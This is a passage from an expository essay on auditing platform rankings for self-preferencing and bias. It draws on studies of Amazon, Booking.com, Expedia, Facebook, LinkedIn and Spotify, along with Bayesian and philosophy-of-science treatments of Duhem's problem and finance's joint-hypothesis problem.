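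Amazon could avoid both conclusions by saying that it had honestly overestimated the appeal of its own products and then corrected the mistake. A company under investigation may well check its ranking more carefully and find a real error, though the timing makes this explanation look convenient. Tastes could also have changed everywhere at once, perhaps because shoppers prefer well-known brands before Christmas, but then the advantage would probably have recovered by March.

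To find out which ranking was better, an auditor could show shoppers pages from August and November, with the brands hidden, and ask which they preferred. She would still need a measure of relevance, but it would only have to identify the better of two lists, and she would already know that the lists differed in their treatment of Amazon's products.

### Hotels that charge less elsewhere

Booking sites such as Booking.com and Expedia earn a commission, typically 10–15% of the price, when a traveller books a hotel through them. If a traveller finds a hotel on Booking.com but books on the hotel's own website, Booking.com earns nothing. Hotels can encourage this by charging less on their own websites. *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2018) examined whether the booking sites give such hotels worse positions in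 their default lists, which Booking.com called "Our top picks" and Expedia called "Recommended".

They start from a ranking that is best for the traveller. Suppose a hotel has a probability *m* of being the right match for her, a stay there is worth *V* to her if it is, and the booking site charges *p*. The expected value of the offer to her is

m × (V − p).

The price on the hotel's own website doesn't appear in this formula, so changing it should not affect the hotel's place in the list. The site's expected income from showing her the hotel is different. If the commission rate is *c* and the probability that she books through the site is *b*, it is

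c × p × b.

A lower price elsewhere reduces *b*, because some travellers will find it and book there.

The researchers collected daily search results for 250 cities in 13 countries between July 2016 and January 2017. They used Kayak, a price comparison site, to get the prices on the hotels' own websites. They could follow more than 18,000 hotels across the sites. They compared each hotel with itself over time, so a good location or an attractive lobby could not explain the results.

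Hotels ranked lower when they were cheaper elsewhere. If a room cost 10% more on Expedia than on the hotel's own website, the hotel ranked about 3.4 places lower than if the prices were equal. On Booking.com, the same gap lowered it by about one place. These are small effects in lists where the average position was over 100, and price gaps below 10% often had no clear effect.

Hotels that joined Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program, which charges a higher commission, rose by about 75 places. The traveller's formula doesn't include the commission rate either, so this is a larger failure of invariance than the one the researchers set out to find. However, Booking.com openly offered hotels more visibility in return for joining.

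The effect of prices elsewhere can arise without any intent to punish hotels. Suppose two hotels both charge €100 on a booking site and pay a 15% commission, and ten of every hundred people who see either hotel decide to stay there. All ten book the first hotel through the site, which earns €150. The second hotel charges €90 on its own website, so three of its ten guests book there, and the site earns only €105. A site that ranks by expected income therefore puts the first hotel higher. Hunold and colleagues prove this in their model and compare such a site with one that deliberately penalizes hotels for charging less elsewhere.

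| How the site ranks | Effect of a lower price elsewhere | Effect if the probability of booking through the site is held equal |
|---|---|---|
| By value to the traveller | None | None |
| By expected income | Worse rank | None |
| With a penalty for lower prices elsewhere | Worse rank | Worse rank |

The last column could distinguish ranking that protects a site's income from ranking that punishes hotels for charging less elsewhere. The researchers controlled for how many bookings each hotel had received through the site in the previous two or three days, and hotels with lower prices elsewhere still tended to rank worse. This would point to a penalty if recent bookings fully captured the probability of booking, but the researchers say they can't be certain of that. *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, the published version of the study, calls the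 results only "consistent with" the idea that the sites discipline hotels.

Timing provides a little more evidence. Expedia's ranking on a given day depended on that day's price gap, and sometimes on earlier gaps, but not on later ones. This counts against the possibility that hotels cut their prices elsewhere because they were already ranking badly. Hotels in the Expedia data averaged only one booking in the previous two days, so Expedia could hardly have detected a drop in a hotel's bookings within a day. The quick response suggests that Expedia used the price gap itself, but it could have done so to punish the hotel or to predict its bookings. The timing evidence for Booking.com is less clear, because the price on the hotel's own website had no significant effect in the smaller sample used for this check.

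Other evidence is also suggestive. Expedia told hotels that their visibility depended partly on how competitive their rates on Expedia were. Booking.com showed the weaker effect, and it had promised competition authorities in 2015 that its algorithm would not directly take into account whether a hotel matched its prices across sites. Expedia also reacted more strongly in France and Germany, where authorities had restricted contracts that stop hotels from charging less elsewhere. This would be expected if Expedia used its ranking as a substitute for such contracts. However, travellers in those countries may have checked hotels' own websites more often, which would also have reduced bookings through Expedia.

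The innocent explanation means that the sites weren't punishing hotels, but it doesn't show that they ranked by relevance. A traveller who books the €90 room directly with the hotel evidently liked it, and a site that treats her departure as a lack of interest misjudges what she wanted. The site could still say that it sincerely uses bookings to estimate relevance and can't see those made elsewhere. It would then be defending its internal measure, and would have to explain why it didn't correct an error that comparing prices would reveal.

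A site could also argue that prices elsewhere do affect relevance, because a guest who learns that she could have paid €10 less may be dissatisfied with her booking. This is a reasonable point about satisfaction, but lowering the hotel's rank is an odd remedy, because it steers her towards another hotel that may suit her less well. A note about the cheaper price would be more useful to a traveller who cares about overpaying.

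### Job adverts in pairs

Platforms that carry adverts also rank them. When someone opens Facebook or LinkedIn, an automatic auction decides which adverts they see, taking into account advertisers' bids and a relevance score that depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook delivered adverts for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences skewed by gender and race, even when the advertiser had targeted a balanced audience. Facebook could reply that some of the people it left out weren't qualified.

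Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out qualifications as the explanation for a skewed audience, without having to measure anyone's qualifications. They ran adverts in pairs, for jobs that required similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differed in their share of women. Delivering pizza for Domino's requires much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If qualifications determined who saw the adverts, both should have reached the same share of women, whatever that share was.

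The researchers ran both adverts at the same time and targeted the same people, so competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online should have affected both equally. LinkedIn reports the county of the people who see an advert but not their gender, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, then inferred viewers' gender from their county. The adverts linked to real vacancies. The experiments cost nearly $5,000 and needed only the access an ordinary advertiser has.

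The researchers repeated each test with three audiences. They first asked the platforms to find people likely to apply ("conversion") and then asked Facebook to show the adverts to as many people as possible ("reach"). The table gives the number of trials with a statistically significant gender difference between the two adverts.

| Jobs | Share of women in the workforce | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
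|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers at Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix | 19% (all staff) and 35% (technical staff) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales staff at Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers | 18% and 62% (industry averages) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the differences in the conversion trials matched the existing workforces. For example, more women saw the Instacart and Netflix adverts. The one significant result on LinkedIn was only just above the threshold. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the LinkedIn result is weak evidence of a skew.

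LinkedIn's good result is weaker than Facebook's bad one, though, because the samples were small. In one trial, LinkedIn showed the Domino's advert 474 times to people whose gender the researchers could infer, including 233 times to women (49.2%). For Instacart, the figures were 426 and 232 (54.5%). The researchers' test divides the difference by its standard error:

√(0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)) ≈ 0.0334,

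Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / 0.0334 ≈ 1.59.

This falls short of the 1.96 required for significance. But a test with samples of this size would miss a real difference of five percentage points more than half the time. LinkedIn also withheld the location in counties where very few people saw an advert, which affected 31% to 44% of views in these trials. The results are stronger evidence against a large skew on LinkedIn than against a small one.

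Imana and colleagues conclude that qualifications can't explain Facebook's skew. Their conclusion depends on how well they matched the jobs. A critic could say that Nvidia and Netflix want different kinds of software engineers, but she would have to find a similar explanation for drivers and sales staff.

The pairs don't rule out a difference in interest. Two jobs that require the same skills may differ in pay, hours or reputation, and women may be more likely than men to respond to an advert from Instacart. A platform that defines relevance as the probability of a response could then show the advert to more women and still claim to rank by relevance. The skew was smaller when the researchers asked for reach instead of conversion, which suggests that predicted responses explain part of it. It didn't disappear, so the advertiser's request for likely applicants can't fully explain it, but Facebook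 may still have considered what users would respond to even when asked for reach.

The researchers answer that employment law may forbid a platform to deliver job adverts unequally on such grounds, even if doing so increases engagement. This is a good reason to investigate the skew, but it changes the meaning of "should not depend". The hotel study assumes that a price elsewhere doesn't affect a traveller's interests, while the legal argument is that a platform must not act on a difference in interests even if one exists. An audit of this kind can show that a platform broke a rule without showing that it gave users adverts they didn't want.

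*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) later extended the design to education. It compared how Meta delivered adverts for DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser universities, which had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment practices, with how it delivered adverts for public universities. In two of the three pairs, the racial make-up of the audiences differed significantly, even after correcting for multiple tests.

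Meta, which owns Facebook, also changed its advertising system after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that Meta's Variance Reduction System monitors who sees adverts for housing, jobs and credit. If men make up a larger share of the audience than of the eligible population, for instance, the system adjusts its bids to reach fewer men or more women.

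As with Amazon, a legal dispute led to a change in ranking that was unrelated to the items or the users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the differences but raised the price of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The study also proposes a method that reaches more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. A platform that makes its results worse to satisfy the law may therefore have had a better way to comply.

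### Replacing one assumption with another

An auditor who uses star ratings assumes that her score measures relevance. In an invariance test, she assumes instead that relevance doesn't depend on a particular factor, such as the shop's profit margin. Duhem's argument still applies, because relevance may depend on that factor. But the second assumption is usually easier to defend because it is weaker. Anyone who thinks that a kettle's relevance is its star rating minus a penalty for slow delivery must also think that it doesn't depend on profit margin, but someone can accept the point about profit margin and reject the formula. The independence assumption is therefore at least as probable as any measure of relevance that implies it, and people who disagree about stars, clicks and surveys may all accept it.

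The assumption that relevance stayed the same is easiest to defend when what changed is remote from the user's experience, such as a commission rate she never sees or a lawsuit she has never heard of. A sudden change also helps, because tastes and product quality usually change slowly. So does having a comparison group that should have moved if tastes or quality had changed. Sometimes the platform has already conceded the assumption. In its March 2024 report, Amazon said its ranking models don't distinguish between its own products and other companies', so it can't easily argue that ownership is part of relevance.

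The assumption is harder to defend when the factor that changes may also predict what users want. Gender may predict interest in a job, and a hotel's price elsewhere may predict whether users regret booking it. The auditor then needs evidence that the connection is absent or too weak to explain the result, and she may have to measure satisfaction after all.

An auditor also learns nothing from an invariance test if the bias never changes. If the shop puts its house kettle first every day, she has no second list to compare with the first. Waldfogel's study has this limitation. The fall from 30 places to 20 is evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own products, but the test can't show whether they deserved the remaining 20.

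## How far doubt about the measure protects the claim

If an auditor can't find a change to use for an invariance test, she has to go back to a measure of relevance that some people will doubt. If the platform then fails the test, she can't determine by logic alone whether the platform or the measure is at fault. She can use probability theory to divide the blame between them, provided she states how likely the result would be if the platform were at fault and how likely it would be if the measure were.

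Suppose the kettle shop has many products of its own, and an auditor finds that they rank too high by her measure. Call this finding E. As before, H is the relevance claim and A is the assumption that the measure is sound. Before the audit, an observer gives H a probability of 0.7 and A a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. He also estimates how likely E would be under each of the four combinations of H and A being true or false.

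| Case | Probability before | Chance of E | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, measure sound | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 5% |
| Claim true, measure bad | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.140 | 35% |
| Claim false, measure sound | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 41% |
| Claim false, measure bad | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 18% |

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says to multiply each case's probability by the chance of E in that case, and then to divide by the total, which is 0.395. The relevance claim is true in the top two rows, so its new probability is

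(0.021 + 0.140) / 0.395 ≈ 0.41.

The observer's confidence that the measure is sound also falls, from 0.6 to about 0.46. If he had been certain that it was sound, his confidence in the claim would have fallen to 0.11, so his doubts limit the fall considerably. They can't prevent it entirely, because his confidence in the claim would still fall to 0.52 even if a bad measure were certain to produce E whether or not the claim was true.

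### When a crude measure is good enough

The auditor could try to remove the doubt by validating her measure before she uses it. If validation raised the probability of A to 0.95 and everything else stayed the same, E would lower the probability of the claim to 0.16.

She could also leave A at 0.6 and look into how the measure goes wrong. The shop's best hope is the second row of the table, in which the shop is honest and a bad measure makes it look guilty. This happens if the measure undervalues the shop's own products in particular, as star ratings may by leaving out delivery speed. If the measure's mistakes have nothing to do with who owns a product, a bad measure will rarely accuse an honest shop. Suppose the chance is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Then

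P(H given E) = 0.7 × 0.05 / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.78) ≈ 0.13,

where 0.78 is the chance of E if the claim is false. The claim has fallen further than it did with the validated measure, although the observer still thinks there is a 40% chance that this one is bad. E even raises his confidence in the measure slightly, to 0.68.

Random errors in the measure matter less when the shop has many products of its own. A measure that errs at random is as likely to undervalue an own-brand kettle as to overvalue it, so a kettle that deserves its place will seem to rank too high about half the time. If the shop has 100 products of its own that all deserve their places, and the errors are independent, the chance that 59 or more seem to rank too high is less than 5%. Testing many products would not help if the measure undervalued them all for the same reason.

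The observer's initial confidence in the shop also affects the result, and a loyal customer might start at 0.9.

| | How many times likelier E is if the claim is false | Claim falls from 0.7 to | Claim falls from 0.9 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.4 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Measure validated (A = 0.95) | 12.2 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Measure's errors unrelated to ownership | 15.6 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

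The first column of figures doesn't depend on how much someone trusted the shop beforehand, so people who disagree about whether to trust it can still agree on those figures. A crude measure can therefore be damaging evidence when there is no reason to expect its errors to correlate with the platform's interest.

### Can probabilities settle who is to blame?

The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard example of this approach in 1979 and reworked it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The moon appears to speed up slightly over the centuries. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained this, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's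 rotation were too small to matter.

Dorling gave Newton's theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. He estimated that only about 2% of the probability on rival theories belonged to theories that could account for such an effect without friction or something like it. On these figures, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the assumption falls to 0.003. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, a refutation "need have astonishingly little effect" on a scientist's confidence in the core of a theory.

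Newton's theory survived mainly because its rivals were equally bad at explaining the moon. Dorling showed that astronomers' greater trust in the theory than in the assumption played only a minor part. If the two starting probabilities are swapped, so that the theory has 0.6 and the assumption 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56 and the assumption drops to 0.07.

Platforms can't count on this. The obvious rival to the relevance claim, that the shop favours its own products, predicts E directly. Dorling contrasted the moon case with cases in the social sciences where a rival theory easily explains the awkward result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, and when they rose instead, many other theories could easily explain the rise. The relevance claim is in a similar position. In the shop example, a loyal customer who starts at 0.9, as confident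 as Dorling's astronomers, ends at 0.73.

Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), argued that the standard solution begs the question against people who think that Duhem's problem can't be solved. Such a sceptic would hardly grant the 0.5 in the second row of the shop's table, since it already says how the evidence bears on the claim when the auxiliary assumption is false. Strevens proposed to isolate the damage that a result does by refuting the combination of theory and auxiliary assumption. For the shop, this means treating E as ruling out the top row and rescaling the other three:

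0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18 + 0.12) ≈ 0.48.

This calculation needs only the probabilities from before the test. The more credible the measure was then, the more the probability of the claim falls. If A had started at 0.95, the claim would fall to 0.10.

Strevens's method assumes that the result bears on the claim only by refuting the combination of claim and measure. Fitelson and Waterman (2005), in *Bayesian confirmation and auxiliary hypotheses revisited*, replied that this assumption is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The shop example supports them. Strevens's method gives 0.48 whether a bad measure would accuse an honest shop half the time or one time in twenty, while the full calculation gives 0.41 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The two methods agree only if E is just as likely when the claim is true and the measure bad as when the claim is false. That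 is close to assuming that the measure's errors line up with the shop's interest, which is usually what the parties dispute. Dorling's version is therefore more useful for an audit, though it requires more estimates.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo rejects the whole approach. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), she describes Dorling's calculation as a homework problem in which one looks for degrees of belief that produce the verdict scientists reached. Anyone who swapped the theory and the assumption throughout the calculation, including how well each one's falsity would explain the result, would blame Newton's theory instead. In her view, the problem of which to blame becomes the problem of justifying the probabilities.

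Mayo asks whether the auxiliary assumption has itself passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. If it hasn't, the anomaly doesn't show that either the theory or the assumption is wrong. Mayo thinks Dorling's 0.003 overstates what the astronomers knew, because they would have needed separate evidence about tidal friction. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues, in the tradition of Karl Popper, that scientists can test auxiliary hypotheses and use the results to decide how to respond to a failed prediction.

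By Mayo's standard, a measure that people trust at only 0.6 has probably not passed a severe test, so the auditor hasn't shown that the shop's claim is false. But the shop also can't call the measure bad without testing it.

Mayo is right that the figures in the table are invented and that a shop's lawyer would invent different ones, but the figures still help identify which disagreement matters. Changing the 0.5 to 0.05 moves the result from 0.41 to 0.13, so an auditor with a limited budget should investigate whether her measure undervalues the shop's own products. That question is much narrower than whether the measure tracks relevance, and she can test it severely, for example by hiding the brand from the judges.

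### When a rebuttal earns credit

After a failed test, a platform usually proposes a different auxiliary assumption, such as that delivery speed matters as well as stars. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly see rescuing a claim this way as a flaw in reasoning, although it also led to the discovery of Neptune. In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell a good rescue from a bad one. He described a research programme as having a hard core, which scientists protect, and a surrounding belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they are willing to change. A change is progressive if it leads to new predictions and observation then confirms at least some of them. If scientists only change the belt to fit results they already have, the programme is degenerating.

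The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory was worth defending if it had already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Even then, he thought, any change made to defend it should leave its central ideas intact, follow from them and lead to new predictions.

The shop's delivery argument meets some of these conditions. The core of its claim is that the list follows what shoppers want, and it is reasonable to infer from this that they want their kettles quickly. If the shop said that relevance includes its profit margin, it would be changing the core. But the relevance claim has a weaker record than Newton's theory, because it has seldom yielded precise predictions. A shop that had published accurate forecasts of how many buyers would return each kettle would deserve more patience.

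The shop chose its revised formula, in which next-day delivery is worth more than half a star, to fit the list the auditor had copied. The fit is therefore not evidence for the formula. But the formula also implies what should happen to the ranking when another maker speeds up its delivery.

If Damson's maker starts next-day delivery, the bonus will raise Damson's score from 3.9 stars to more than 4.4, and it should climb from fifth place to at least third. This is a new prediction, but it hardly helps the shop, because a shop that rewarded fast delivery and also always put its own kettle first would move Damson up too.

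Alder is a better test, because the formula puts it first if it also arrives the next day. A shop that protects its own kettle would keep Alder second. Suppose that after the audit, an observer thinks the delivery explanation has a 40% chance of being right and self-preferencing a 60% chance. He expects Alder to reach the top with probability 0.9 on the delivery explanation and 0.1 on the other. If Alder does reach the top, the delivery explanation rises to

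0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%.

If Alder stays below the house kettle, the probability of the explanation falls to 7%. The shop might then say that Alder's box is unattractive, but unless this second explanation also predicts something new, it is only an ad hoc defence.

The auditor should record the prediction before anyone sees the outcome. It is also better to check many products that have switched to faster delivery, because a shop that knows an auditor is watching one product can change that product's rank.

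Amazon's defence of the Buy Box also had a testable implication, that merchants who used Amazon's own shipping would face no disadvantage. Raval found a 16% penalty for these merchants, which counts against the defence.

A successful prediction doesn't prove the relevance claim because, as Mayo points out, Lakatos conceded that scientists could defend any "hard core" of central assumptions progressively, with changes that lead to successful new predictions. The claim may also be left unsettled if the platform names a missing factor and no one measures it. Meehl (1978) similarly complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology tend to be neither refuted nor corroborated, and fade away as people lose interest.

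### How finance has lived with the problem

Financial economists have faced a similar problem for more than half a century. They call a market efficient if its prices fully reflect all available information, but Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, pointed out that this definition is too general to test. To judge whether a share's price properly reflects news about the company, an economist needs a model of the return investors require for holding the share, which may depend on its risk. Fama called some such assumption "the unavoidable price one must pay" to give the theory empirical content.

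Suppose a group of shares earns 9% a year but, according to the model, investors should require only 6%. The shares may be priced too low, or the model may underestimate their risk. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because they can test market efficiency only together with a model. In audit terms, efficiency is the claim and the model is the measure.

In a passage reprinted in The Capital Spectator's *Fama, Market Efficiency, and the Latest Recap*, Fama later wrote that the problem was obvious only in hindsight. Much of the early research had tested whether past returns predicted future ones. In an efficient market, they can still do so if the returns that investors require vary predictably, which they probably do.

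By the time of Fama's second review, *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), economists had estimated that as much as 40% of the variation in returns over two to ten years was predictable. This could mean that irrational bubbles inflate and burst, or that investors reasonably demand higher returns at some times than at others. Fama leaned towards the rational explanation because the variation was common to shares and corporate bonds and plausibly related to business conditions, but he admitted that the tests didn't establish it and probably never could.

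He nevertheless denied that the research was pointless, because it had changed what economists believed about returns, and they largely agreed on the facts even when they disagreed about efficiency. Auditors can aim for the same kind of agreement. Amazon and its critics might both accept that Waldfogel found a 24-place advantage for Amazon's own brands, while still disagreeing about the reason for it.

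Fama also noted that the model matters much less in event studies, which look at how a share's price moves around an announcement. If investors require 10% a year, that is about 0.04% per trading day, so a model that doubles that figure is off by only 0.04 percentage points a day. That error is irrelevant when a takeover bid lifts a share by 20% in a day. But testing whether a fund manager's extra 1% a year reflects private information requires a model accurate to well within a percentage point a year, and Fama called the evidence on professional managers "murky".

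*Joint Hypothesis Problems in Life* describes another solution from finance, "near-arbitrage" tests. These compare assets with almost the same promised payments, which should therefore have almost the same price under any sensible model. Raval's comparison of two offers for the same video game, with the same delivery date, works in much the same way.

Both methods address narrower questions than the one economists started with. An event study can show that a price reacted to news within a day, but the price may have been too high both before and after. Similarly, Amazon's own products may have ranked too high both before and after October 2023.

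## Whether quality the auditor cannot see explains the result

If a shop ranks its own kettles above other brands, it can reply that its kettles are better. An auditor can check this by comparing house kettles with rivals that have the same price, star rating and delivery time. If the house kettles still tend to rank higher, those three features can't be the reason. This is called a conditioning-on-observables test, and it holds equal only the features the auditor can see. Waldfogel's 24-place figure for Amazon's own products came from such a test, so it may partly reflect hidden quality.

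Few products have an exact twin, so auditors usually rely on regression, a statistical method that estimates how rank changes with each feature while the others stay the same. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, applied it to the searches of 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States. The shoppers installed a browser extension in 2022 that recorded 3,019 searches and 228,281 results, so the researchers worked with the personalized pages that real customers saw. They estimated

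rank = α × (1 for an Amazon brand, otherwise 0) + β × (1 for an advertised product, otherwise 0) + γ × (other features) + error,

with a separate starting level for each search. A negative α means that Amazon's brands stand nearer the top than similar products in the same search.

| What the researchers held equal | Advantage of Amazon's brands | Advantage of advertised products |
|---|---|---|
| The search | 6.16 places | 7.09 places |
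| Also price, reviews, delivery, availability and match with the query | 3.84 places | 6.55 places |
| Also whether the brand is well known | 3.87 places | 6.55 places |

The visible features explain more than a third of the original advantage, because Amazon's brands tend to be cheap and well reviewed. The remaining advantage of 3.84 places has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 5.8, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Fame doesn't seem to explain it either. The researchers identified 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, and these had no significant advantage. But the researchers couldn't see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that these rates may justify the higher ranks of Amazon's brands.

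Jürgensmeier and Skiera (*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, 2024) ran the same kind of test and got the opposite result. They compared Amazon Basics products with close substitutes from other sellers in France, Britain and Germany. Their measure, visibility, combined a product's ranks across many search terms, giving more weight to popular terms and to positions that people often click. After accounting for the product features they could observe, they found Amazon Basics products 46% to 49.5% less visible than the substitutes. The two studies covered different countries and brands, and this one used anonymous searches, so both results could be correct. Unobserved quality could also have distorted either result.

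### How an honest ranking can fail the test

We can calculate how large a false finding hidden quality can produce. Suppose the platform ranks only by an item's true relevance, R, and that R is on average d higher for favoured items than for the others. The auditor can't see R, so she uses a score, S, which equals R plus random error. The score's reliability, λ, is the share of the variation in S among items in the same group that reflects real differences in relevance. It ranges from 0, when the score is pure noise, to 1, when the score has no error.

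When an item scores one point above its group's average, part of that point is probably luck, so the best guess is that its relevance is only λ points above the average.

Now take λ = 0.6, and let relevance average 4.0 stars among other brands' kettles and 4.5 among house kettles, so that d = 0.5. The auditor finds one kettle from each group with a score of 4.2. Her best guesses of their true relevance should be

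other brand: 4.0 + 0.6 × (4.2 − 4.0) = 4.12,

house: 4.5 + 0.6 × (4.2 − 4.5) = 4.32.

The house kettle should rank higher, by a margin of 0.20 stars, even though the scores are identical. An auditor who treats equal scores as equal relevance will mistake its higher rank for favouritism.

The general formula follows the same steps. The two groups differ by d in relevance and, on average, by d in score. The regression credits each point of score with only λ points of relevance, so the scores account for λd of the difference. What remains is

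d − λd = (1 − λ)d,

and the regression attributes it to ownership. If the score also understates favoured items by m, for instance because it leaves out their fast delivery, the groups differ in score by only d − m. The spurious advantage becomes

d − λ(d − m) = (1 − λ)d + λm.

With m = 0.1, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 stars. The formula assumes that the score is equally reliable in both groups and that relevance rises linearly with the score.

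| Favoured items' true lead (d) | Reliability (λ) | Understatement (m) | Spurious advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.20 |

A more reliable score reduces the error, but even a perfectly reliable score does not remove m, because it can consistently rate the shop's products too low.

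In the last row, the shop's own kettles are worse than other brands', so an honest ranking seems to disadvantage them. If the shop secretly added 0.20 stars to each of its own kettles, the two effects would cancel out and the auditor would find nothing. Hidden quality can therefore conceal real favouritism, as well as make an honest ranking look like favouritism.

### Comparing how items do after the ranking

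An outcome-based test compares the rank the platform chose with what happened afterward. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) explain the idea in *Playlisting Favorites* with the example of a firm that scores job applicants. If the women it hires do better at work than men with the same score, the firm has scored women too low. Researchers have used this reasoning to study policing, bail and journal publication, among other decisions.

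In the kettle shop, an auditor might look at every kettle the shop displayed in third place for similar searches. Suppose other brands sold ten kettles per thousand views there and house kettles sold seven. The shop had placed them as though they were equally appealing, so it had ranked its own too high. It can't explain the gap by saying that house kettles have a good feature missing from the auditor's data, because shoppers who valued that feature would have bought more of them. The auditor needs sales figures for this test, but she doesn't need to list everything that makes a kettle good.

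Aguiar and colleagues applied the test to Spotify's New Music Friday playlists, for which the company's staff choose and rank 50 new songs a week in each country. They studied the top 20 songs on the lists of 26 countries from April to December 2017. Major record labels owned part of Spotify, so one might have expected its staff to favour their songs.

They first checked that the curators (the staff who made the lists) were roughly trying to put the songs with the best prospects first. Songs in first place had a better than 80% chance of entering the country's daily top 200, compared with about 25% for songs in tenth place. Earlier research had found that about half of this relationship came from the exposure a high place provides, and the other half from the curators' ability to predict which songs people would like.

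At the same rank, songs from independent labels later got fewer streams than songs from major labels. The gap was about the usual difference between songs two places apart, so the curators favoured the independents by about two places. They also favoured songs by women, by an average of 1.4 places, but only outside the top ten.

Aguiar and colleagues also estimated how much the curators seemed to value independent-label streams relative to major-label ones. Suppose an independent song in second place gets 70,000 streams, while major-label songs get 112,000 in first place and 84,000 in third. A curator who ranks the independent song above the third-placed one must value each of its streams at least 84/70 = 1.2 times as much as a major-label stream, but no more than 112/70 = 1.6 times as much, or she would have put it first. The researchers applied this reasoning to all the ranks and estimated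 that the curators valued independent labels' streams 40% more than major labels' streams.

"Favoured" has a narrow meaning here. A curator who sincerely overestimated independent music would fail the test, as would one who wanted to promote it. The test also takes listeners' tastes as given, so a curator who gave women worse places because listeners were prejudiced against them would pass.

In *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, Haupt (2026) argues that outcome-based tests make the right comparison when we can estimate the outcomes other rankings would have produced.

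### The two tests on simulated and real data

In *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) compared the tests in simulated markets where they knew whether the platform was biased. A product's potential sales depended on a feature that the auditor could see, an equally important one that only the platform could see, and chance. They tried nine levels of bias, from strongly against the platform's own products to strongly in their favour, and combined each with seven levels of correlation between the hidden feature and whether the platform owned the product. They ran 500 simulations for each combination, each with 200 markets of 50 products.

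The conditioning-on-observables test correctly identified the direction or absence of bias in 78% of cases, and the outcome-based test in 98%. When there was no bias, the conditioning-on-observables test was right only 13% of the time. When there was a small bias, it found a significant bias in the opposite direction in 28.6% of cases. The outcome-based test never got the direction wrong, and its only errors were failures to detect small biases.

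The 13% is an average over seven correlations, only one of which was zero. When Reimers and Waldfogel let the auditor see the hidden feature, the test correctly found no bias 93% of the time. If it did equally well with the feature hidden at zero correlation, and failed at the other six levels, it would be right in 93% / 7 = 13% of cases, which matches their result. So with this much data, the test almost always finds bias in an honest platform if its products differ in hidden quality, and almost never does otherwise. The 13% therefore depends on which correlations the researchers chose to simulate, and is not the chance that a real audit of an honest platform will give the right answer.

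The outcome-based test's 98% also came from favorable conditions. In the simulation, an unbiased platform maximized sales, position affected every product in the same way, and the auditor knew exactly how much each product sold. Any of these conditions could fail in a real market.

Reimers and Waldfogel then applied both tests to real data.

| Data | Group tested | Conditioning-on-observables test | Outcome-based test |
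|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon e-books, 2022 | Amazon's own titles | 5.2 places too high | Much too high, with nearly all belonging last |
| Expedia hotels, 2013 | Hotels in chains | 0.67 places too low | 2.1 places too low |
| Spotify songs, 2017 | Major-label songs | 1.2 places too high | 4.2 places too low |

Expedia owned no hotels, so the researchers tested whether it treated chains differently. Both tests suggest a small bias against chains. The figures in the table come from the paper's text. The paper's regression results imply 0.57 and 1.77 places instead, but either way the outcome-based estimate is about three times as large as the other.

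The two tests find opposite biases on Spotify, and the error formula suggests why. If the outcome-based test is right, hidden quality worth about 5.4 places made a bias of 4.2 places against major-label songs look like a bias of 1.2 places in their favour. This is plausible because the researchers could measure a song's tempo and the artist's earlier success, but not whether the song was catchy.

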